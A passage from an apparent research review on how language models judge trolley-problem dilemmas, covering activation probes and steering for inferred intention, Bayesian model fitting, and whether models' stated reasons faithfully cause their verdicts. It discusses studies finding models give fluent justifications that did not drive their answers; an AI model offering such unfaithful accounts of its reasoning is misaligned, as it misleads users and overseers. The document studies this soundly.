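The edits may also have changed the answer without changing the inferred intention. The activations just before an answer contain information about what the answer will be. Agents who act deliberately usually get higher responsibility ratings, so a probe trained on these activations to detect deliberate action may partly learn to detect that the answer will be "high". Moving the activations along the probe's direction would then raise the rating directly. Random directions and scrambled labels do not control for this, because neither gives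 a direction that is related to the answer in the same way.

Editing the model earlier reduces the worry. Yu and colleagues trained new probes on the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. These probes already identified the factors with an average accuracy of 73.8% across models, layers and factors, compared with 71.1% just before the answer. The earlier edits still moved some final answers as predicted, most often in the Llama models, but the results varied a good deal between layers and factors. The evidence that a representation of intention influences the judgment from early on is therefore weaker than the evidence from the late edits.

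A balanced set of stories would help to separate a factor such as intention from the verdict. Shi (2026) balanced questions this way for a different distinction in *Rule vs. Consequence*. Half of the questions asked whether an act was acceptable given a social rule, half asked whether it was acceptable considering its effects, and each half contained equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable acts. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the question-type direction was almost unrelated to the verdict direction. Pushing the Qwen model along the question-type direction nevertheless shifted its verdicts by an average of at least one standard deviation in three of four groups of questions.

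Shi's probe may also have learned some wording. On 32 newly written items, it identified the question type 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search. The steering result is still relevant to the separate-effects structure because it shows that a question's framing can shift a verdict without any change in the agent's intention. The phrase "as a means to" in the OffTheRails stories could have the same effect.

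Showing that a model's judgments of blame depend on inferred intention does not show that its judgments of permissibility do. If a model shared Thomson's view, changing its representation of intention would change its answers about blame but not about permissibility, and the edits by Yu and colleagues would look equally successful. The judgments they steered also do not always match human ones. Of the 32 models they tested, Grok-4.3 agreed best with the psychologists, but it chose the same level only 58% of the time.

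To test the doctrine directly, a researcher would need a probe for whether the agent acted to bring about the harm. In the training stories, the agent should act deliberately and foresee the harm, which should be a means in some stories and a side effect in others. Each group should contain as many permitted acts as forbidden ones. The researcher would then push the activations at the end of the loop story towards "harm not intended" and ask whether throwing the switch is permissible. If approval rose to the level of the man-in-front case, and the same push barely changed the verdict there, intention would probably be part of the cause. If the model's answer about Hank's aim changed but its verdict on the loop case did not, the separate-effects structure would be more plausible.

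### Fitting the Bayesian model to a language model

Researchers have to rely on answers when they study commercial models whose activations are not public. They could fit the 2015 model to those answers, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted it to people's, and test whether inferred intention helps to predict the verdicts. None of the language-model studies described so far does this. Fränken and colleagues collected judgments of intention as well as moral verdicts, but analysed them with regressions and correlations, not with a model of the agent's choice.

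The tester would start with the 11 configurations from 2015, in which strangers or Hank's brother stand on the two tracks, and add the loop and man-in-front cases. The tester would also place each story in several unfamiliar settings. In one conversation, the tester would ask the model whether the act was permissible, and in a separate one, whether Hank acted in order to kill the person or people on the side track. The tester would then calculate the percentage of "yes" answers to each question.

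The fit has two stages. In the first, the tester uses only the answers about intention to estimate what the language model assumes about people like Hank, such as how often they are malicious and how much they value a brother. The Bayesian model then computes the probability of intended harm for every story. In the second stage, the tester uses some of the permissibility verdicts to fit three competing formulas:

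- an intention-only version, in which the verdict depends on the computed probability of intended harm;
- a utility-only version, in which it depends on the value of the lives saved minus the value of those lost;
- a combined version, which is a weighted sum of the two.

Fitting intention first matters because the 11 configurations and the loop case supply only 12 average verdicts. Estimating all nine of the 2015 model's adjustable numbers from them would leave little to test.

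The computed probabilities also have an advantage over the language model's own intention ratings for predicting verdicts. If disapproval makes a model call a harm intended, its ratings will predict its verdicts very well because both reflect that disapproval. The computed probability comes from Hank's choice among his options, so disapproval of a particular story can't affect it in the same way. Disapproval could still have some effect through the first stage, where the tester estimates the parameters from those ratings.

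Stories about strangers alone can hardly distinguish the formulas, because the intention score and the lives score rise and fall together. Their correlation is 0.94 in the hand calculations for five against one, one against one and one against five. Stories involving the brother can distinguish the formulas. A fair utility-only version should let him count for more than one life. But however much he is worth, the version's curve is symmetrical, so the approval for killing five strangers to save the brother and the approval for killing the brother to save five strangers must add up to 100%. The combined version gives 62% and 67%, which add up to 129%.

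Suppose that a language model permits killing the five in 60 of 100 answers and killing the brother in 65 of 100. The utility-only version can match the first figure by valuing the brother at about 6.4 lives, but it then predicts 40% for the second. The combined version, with its parameters from 2015, predicts 67%. To compare them on the held-out case, the tester adds up the logarithm of the probability that each gave to every answer:

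- Utility only: 65 × ln 0.40 + 35 × ln 0.60 = −77.4
- Combined: 65 × ln 0.67 + 35 × ln 0.33 = −64.8

The combined version scores 12.6 higher, and higher is better. That margin would be decisive if the answers came from 100 different people, but 100 answers from one model to one text are not independent evidence about how it judges such cases. The tester should hold out whole settings rather than single answers, and check whether the same version scores higher in most of them. A term for general leniency would also relax the 100% rule, so the tester should try adding one to the utility-only version.

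The loop case is the most informative test, but its results are also the easiest to overfit. The utility-only version predicts the same verdict as in the man-in-front case, because the same people live and die. The other two versions predict a difference only if the collision counts as intended harm. With a free parameter for how often it does, they could fit any approval rate from 16% (always) to 84% (never).

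The tester can estimate that parameter from the answers about intention. Suppose 40% of the language model's answers state that Hank threw the switch in order to harm the man on the loop. The formula then predicts 0.4 × 16% + 0.6 × 84%, or about 57% approval, without using any verdicts on the loop. A match between predictions and verdicts across many loop-like stories would support the combined version, though a model that reached its verdict first and attributed intention afterwards could also produce one. Testing the story of the two switches as well would help distinguish these explanations, because in that story the evidence of malice comes from Hank's choice and the outcome stays the same.

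If a model always permits turning the trolley to save more people and never permits the reverse, any formula with a steep enough curve will fit its verdicts, so the test would need ratings or token probabilities instead. Some models in the chairman experiment were this consistent, always saying yes to one story and no to the other. Even if the intention version fits clearly better, that would show only that inferred intention predicts the verdicts. A language model might have learned the pattern from human verdicts in its training text without doing anything like inverse planning.

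Researchers have combined language models with inverse planning on non-moral tasks. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o infer which restaurant a person liked best. The person walked towards a Japanese restaurant, found it closed and went back to a Chinese one. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave a probability of 1.2% that the person preferred Japanese food first and Chinese second, the explanation that best fits this route. Applying Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's estimates of how likely each step would be under each possible preference instead gave a probability of 48.4%.

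In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn written instructions and pictures into a small formal model of an agent and its surroundings. A separate program then inferred the agent's goals and beliefs. The results matched human judgments better than those of much larger models working alone, but were significantly worse when Gemini did the inference itself.

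A system of this kind could compute the probability of intended harm for moral stories in plain prose, without anyone having to draw an influence diagram for each one. But the language model would choose the variables, and the verdict on the loop case would depend on whether it represented the collision and the death as separate variables.

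## Whether the reasons models give match the verdicts

Suppose a language model permits throwing the switch in the switch case but forbids it in the loop case, and explains that the loop plan needs the man's body to stop the trolley. This reason *matches* the verdicts because it cites the feature that distinguishes the two cases. If the model had written that killing is always wrong, its reason would not match, because throwing the switch kills someone in both cases.

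A matching reason may still have nothing to do with the verdict. The model might have reacted to the odd shape of the track, then mentioned using the man because philosophers often do so when discussing loop cases. A reason is *faithful* if changing the feature it cites changes both the reason and the verdict. Putting a heavy weight behind the man, as in the man-in-front case, changes this feature because his body is no longer needed to stop the trolley. If the model now permits the act and no longer mentions using anyone, the reason is faithful. If it stops mentioning the use of the man but still forbids the act, something else produced the verdict.

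Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, or how convincing it seems to a reader. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) tests for faithfulness by checking that a model responds to changes that should matter and ignores those that should not. In the loop case, renaming Hank should change neither the verdict nor the reason.

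*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example of a stated reason that apparently had little influence on a model's answer. The model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and its reasoning treated location as a key feature. When the researchers edited the text to make the conclusion more plausible, the model still answered that it did not follow.

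A reason that matches the verdict may still not have caused it, because the model could derive the reason and the verdict separately from the story. If the model gives its reasons before its verdict, a tester can check this by deleting the sentence about using the man as a means, then letting the model continue to see whether the verdict changes.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared the reasons models write before a decision with those they write after it. They gave 640 dilemmas to more than 50 models. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, the car is about to kill one of two groups, and the model must choose which to save. The groups vary in size, age, gender, fitness and social status.

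The researchers read about 100 responses and drew up a list of 16 rationales. They classed eight as consequentialist (based on outcomes), such as saving the most lives and saving whoever will contribute most to society. They classed the other eight as deontological (based on duties or rules), such as treating everyone equally and protecting the vulnerable. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then identified and ranked the rationales in each response. On a sample that humans also labeled, its precision was 0.845 (the share of its labels that matched the human labels) and its recall was 0.859 (the share of the human labels that it found).

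The score for a response is the difference between the two kinds of rationale, divided by the total:

Gap = (consequentialist − deontological) / (consequentialist + deontological + other)

Each response is scored from −1 (wholly deontological) to +1 (wholly consequentialist). The first-ranked rationale has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. A response that cites the number of lives (consequentialist) first and equality (deontological) second therefore scores (1 − 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.33.

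| When the model gives its reasons | Average gap | Saves the larger group, when sizes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 0.052 | 79% |
| After the decision | 0.230 | 64% |

Samway and colleagues conclude that reasoning before a decision favours deontological principles, while explanations afterwards shift towards consequentialist ones. But the reasoning before the decision is very slightly consequentialist on average, so it is deontological only relative to the later explanations. The subject of the dilemma mattered more than whether the reasoning came before or after the decision. Before the decision, the gap between consequentialist and deontological reasoning averaged 0.364 for dilemmas about age and −0.143 for dilemmas about gender.

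They suggest that a model that decides first relies on patterns from its training, such as associations with particular kinds of people, and then constructs a consequentialist justification. Another, simpler explanation is that the two groups are the same size in half of the dilemmas, so the principle that all lives are equal gives no reason to choose either. A model that has already chosen a doctor over a criminal has to give a reason that favours the doctor, such as future contribution, while a model that has not yet chosen can discuss equality first.

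Across models, how often a model saved the larger group also correlated more strongly with the rationales in reasoning written before the decision than with those in explanations written afterward. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier reasoning is more faithful, though they say they cannot establish causation. More capable models might both write more about equality and save more people, without either causing the other.

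These results bear only indirectly on means and side effects. In every dilemma, one group's death contributes nothing to the other's survival, and none of the 16 rationales mentions intention or using someone as a means. A model could therefore score as strongly deontological without distinguishing means from side effects. Appeals to equality, which count as deontological, were even associated with saving the larger group more often. The study does show that testers should record whether a model gave its reason before or after its verdict.

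The pattern may also differ in models trained to reason at length before they answer. Samway and colleagues compared six of these with similar ordinary models, and five gave more consequentialist reasons than their counterparts, with increases of 0.03 to 0.34.

### Moral stages and choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for a mismatch between reasons and choices within the same response. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, in which people reason from punishment and self-interest at Stages 1 and 2, from social expectations and rules at Stages 3 and 4, and from abstract principles such as universal rights at Stages 5 and 6.

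The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. They asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or an answer in the role of a moral philosopher. Other language models assigned a stage of moral development to each of more than 600 responses.

Stage 5 or 6 accounted for 86% of these responses, compared with about 20% for human adults. Reasons and choices were generally associated, with a Cramér's *V* of 0.61 (on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models regularly gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. It was greatest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

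The study concludes that training may teach models to talk like mature moral thinkers without teaching them to reason that way. Its evidence that models' reasons are decoupled from their choices depends on assigning each choice a Kohlberg stage, which is questionable because the stages describe reasons. A person at any stage can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it alone. The study's charts sort choices into rule-breaking and rule-following, and treat rule-breaking as fitting the highest stages. Under that coding, a model could count as decoupled if it refuses to throw the switch in the loop case because nobody should use a person as a mere means, even though that reason supports its choice.

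The stages are also too broad to test whether a model's reasons match its verdicts. "Every life counts equally" and "nobody may use a person as a mere means" could both count as Stage 6, but the first supports turning the trolley in the loop case and the second opposes it.

The overall results put 10% of responses at Stage 4, but a breakdown by model shows Stage 4 responses only from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. They make up about 11% of each model's responses, which would be less than 2% of the total. No human annotators checked the stages. Three judge models gave similar average stages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but could still have disagreed on individual responses. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be partly circular, because the descriptions of the highest stages resemble what developers train models to write.

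The Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* describes a different mismatch between models' statements and their choices. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek dilemmas in which both options had a serious moral cost. The models described the choices as difficult, yet all four chose the same option in nearly 87% of trials, usually the one that protected workers' safety. People in earlier research chose roughly at random. But someone can find a choice hard and still make it consistently, as a judge may agonise over every case of a certain kind and always decide it the same way.

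### Grading the reasoning separately

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, 33 also asked for justifications, and 27 graded the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the justifications were the real grounds for the verdicts.

Some graders in these papers checked for contradictions or invented facts, some rated how sophisticated the reasoning was, and others assigned it a Kohlberg stage. Snoswell and colleagues want graders to look for a valid argument that identifies the morally relevant features of a case, connects them to reasons and reaches a sensible conclusion. They also argue that a justification has value only if the model would treat the same considerations as binding in similar cases. A model that objects to using the man in the loop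 case, for example, should also object when the same structure appears in a story about toxic gas.

*MoReBench*, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas, grades models on their reasoning because such dilemmas can have several defensible answers. Philosophers listed criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma, and a language model judges whether a response meets each criterion. The criteria cover whether the response identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, gives helpful guidance and avoids harmful advice.

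Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test underestimated leading models, which had initially seemed to do rather poorly. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the analyses by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 68% and 72% on the philosophers' rubrics. When the same models wrote their own rubrics, these covered between 84% and 89% of what the philosophers had listed. The models had recognised many considerations that they left out of their analyses.

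Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the 11,450 human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should not depend on one line of argument. After they had language models rewrite those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Part of that rise may reflect easier criteria. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and the benchmark scored both models. The small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 on the revised test, almost level with GPT-5.4 at 89.9, so the test now hardly separates strong models from weak ones.

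Neither version would show whether a model's reason matches its verdict. A response to the loop case could earn credit for mentioning that the plan uses the man, then permit or forbid the act for some other reason. Zhu and Lazar concede that the rubric method can't test whether a recommendation coheres with the argument for it. They also leave open whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

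Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reconstruct moral arguments, including one about the Means Principle, which concerns harming people as a means. A model could reconstruct this argument flawlessly without applying it in its own verdicts.

### Reasons that mention means or intention

No published study appears to count how often the reasons models give for matched stories cite intention, using someone as a means, or double effect. Such a count, taken over a large set of reasons, would be the most useful evidence. Fränken and colleagues released the responses of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 to the OffTheRails stories, including step-by-step reasoning, but analysed only the ratings.

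A model could produce a seemingly perfect reason by copying the phrase "as a means to" from the story. The reason would be more convincing if the model explained in its own words how the good outcome depended on the harm, especially if the story did not use the phrase.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) lists verdicts, with supporting quotations, for 31 responses that a small model released in 2024 gave to trolley cases. One response defends diverting the trolley as "prioritizing the greater good". Another sets out the utilitarian argument for diverting it but doesn't clearly endorse that argument. Neither reason could explain different verdicts in the switch and loop cases, since the same number of people live and die in both.

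### An invented example

The table shows four made-up examples of how a model might answer the switch and loop cases. The tester presents each case in a separate conversation.

| Verdicts | Reason given in the loop case | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Permits the switch, forbids the loop | The five live only because the trolley hits the man | The reason matches the verdicts but may not be faithful |
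| Permits the switch, forbids the loop | Killing is always wrong | The reason does not match, because it would forbid the switch too |
| Permits both | The plan uses the man, but saving five lives justifies it | The model has noticed the role of the harm but does not treat it as decisive |
| Permits both | Five lives outweigh one | The reason is consistent with both verdicts, but the model may have missed the difference |

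A model that permits both cases and writes that the plan uses the man is consistent. Its verdicts agree with Thomson's, and Kamm's doctrine of triple effect also permits the act. It would contradict itself if it wrote that nobody may ever use a person this way and then permitted the act.

If the model forbids the loop case but gives a reason that doesn't match its verdicts, those verdicts may still depend on the role of the harm. The mismatch shows only that the stated reason can't explain why the verdicts differ. If the model permits both cases and cites only the number of lives at stake, the tester can check separately whether it detected that the rescue in the loop case depends on the man.

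The tester checks whether a matching reason is faithful by adding the heavy weight behind the man. Suppose that the model forbids the act in 40 of 100 conversations about the loop case and mentions using the man in 36 of those 40. With the weight added, it forbids the act in 38 of 100 but mentions using him in only two. The reason is unfaithful because it has mostly disappeared while the verdict has hardly changed. If the number of conversations in which the model forbids the act had also fallen, say to 12, both the verdict and the reason would depend on the role of the harm.

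### The comparison with people

People, too, often fail to give reasons that match their verdicts, as Hauser and colleagues found with the loop and man-in-front cases. A model that distinguishes those cases but explains itself badly would therefore resemble most people who distinguish them. A poor explanation would not show that the verdicts were arbitrary, for the model or for people.

A good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person. Some people admit that they cannot justify their verdicts, whereas a language model will usually produce a fluent justification if asked. Its training text also contains many discussions of double effect, so it could learn to cite the right principle for the loop case without using that principle to decide.

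The human participants explained their judgments after making them, so the closest equivalent is an explanation that a model gives after its verdict. Reasoning that a model writes beforehand can influence its verdict, so comparing that reasoning with people's explanations would give the model an advantage.

Faithfulness, however, is easier to test in a model than in a person. A person who has just judged the loop case will remember it when judging an edited version, whereas a model can judge the edited version repeatedly, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the original.

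How much a mismatch matters depends on how the model is used. For a psychologist simulating human judgments, a model that explains its verdicts as badly as people do may be more realistic. A mismatch is more harmful to someone seeking moral advice, because they may apply the model's stated reason to their next decision. If the stated reason is that an act was wrong because it used someone as a means, but the verdict depended on the act being a shove, the advice will mislead them when someone is used as a means without being shoved.
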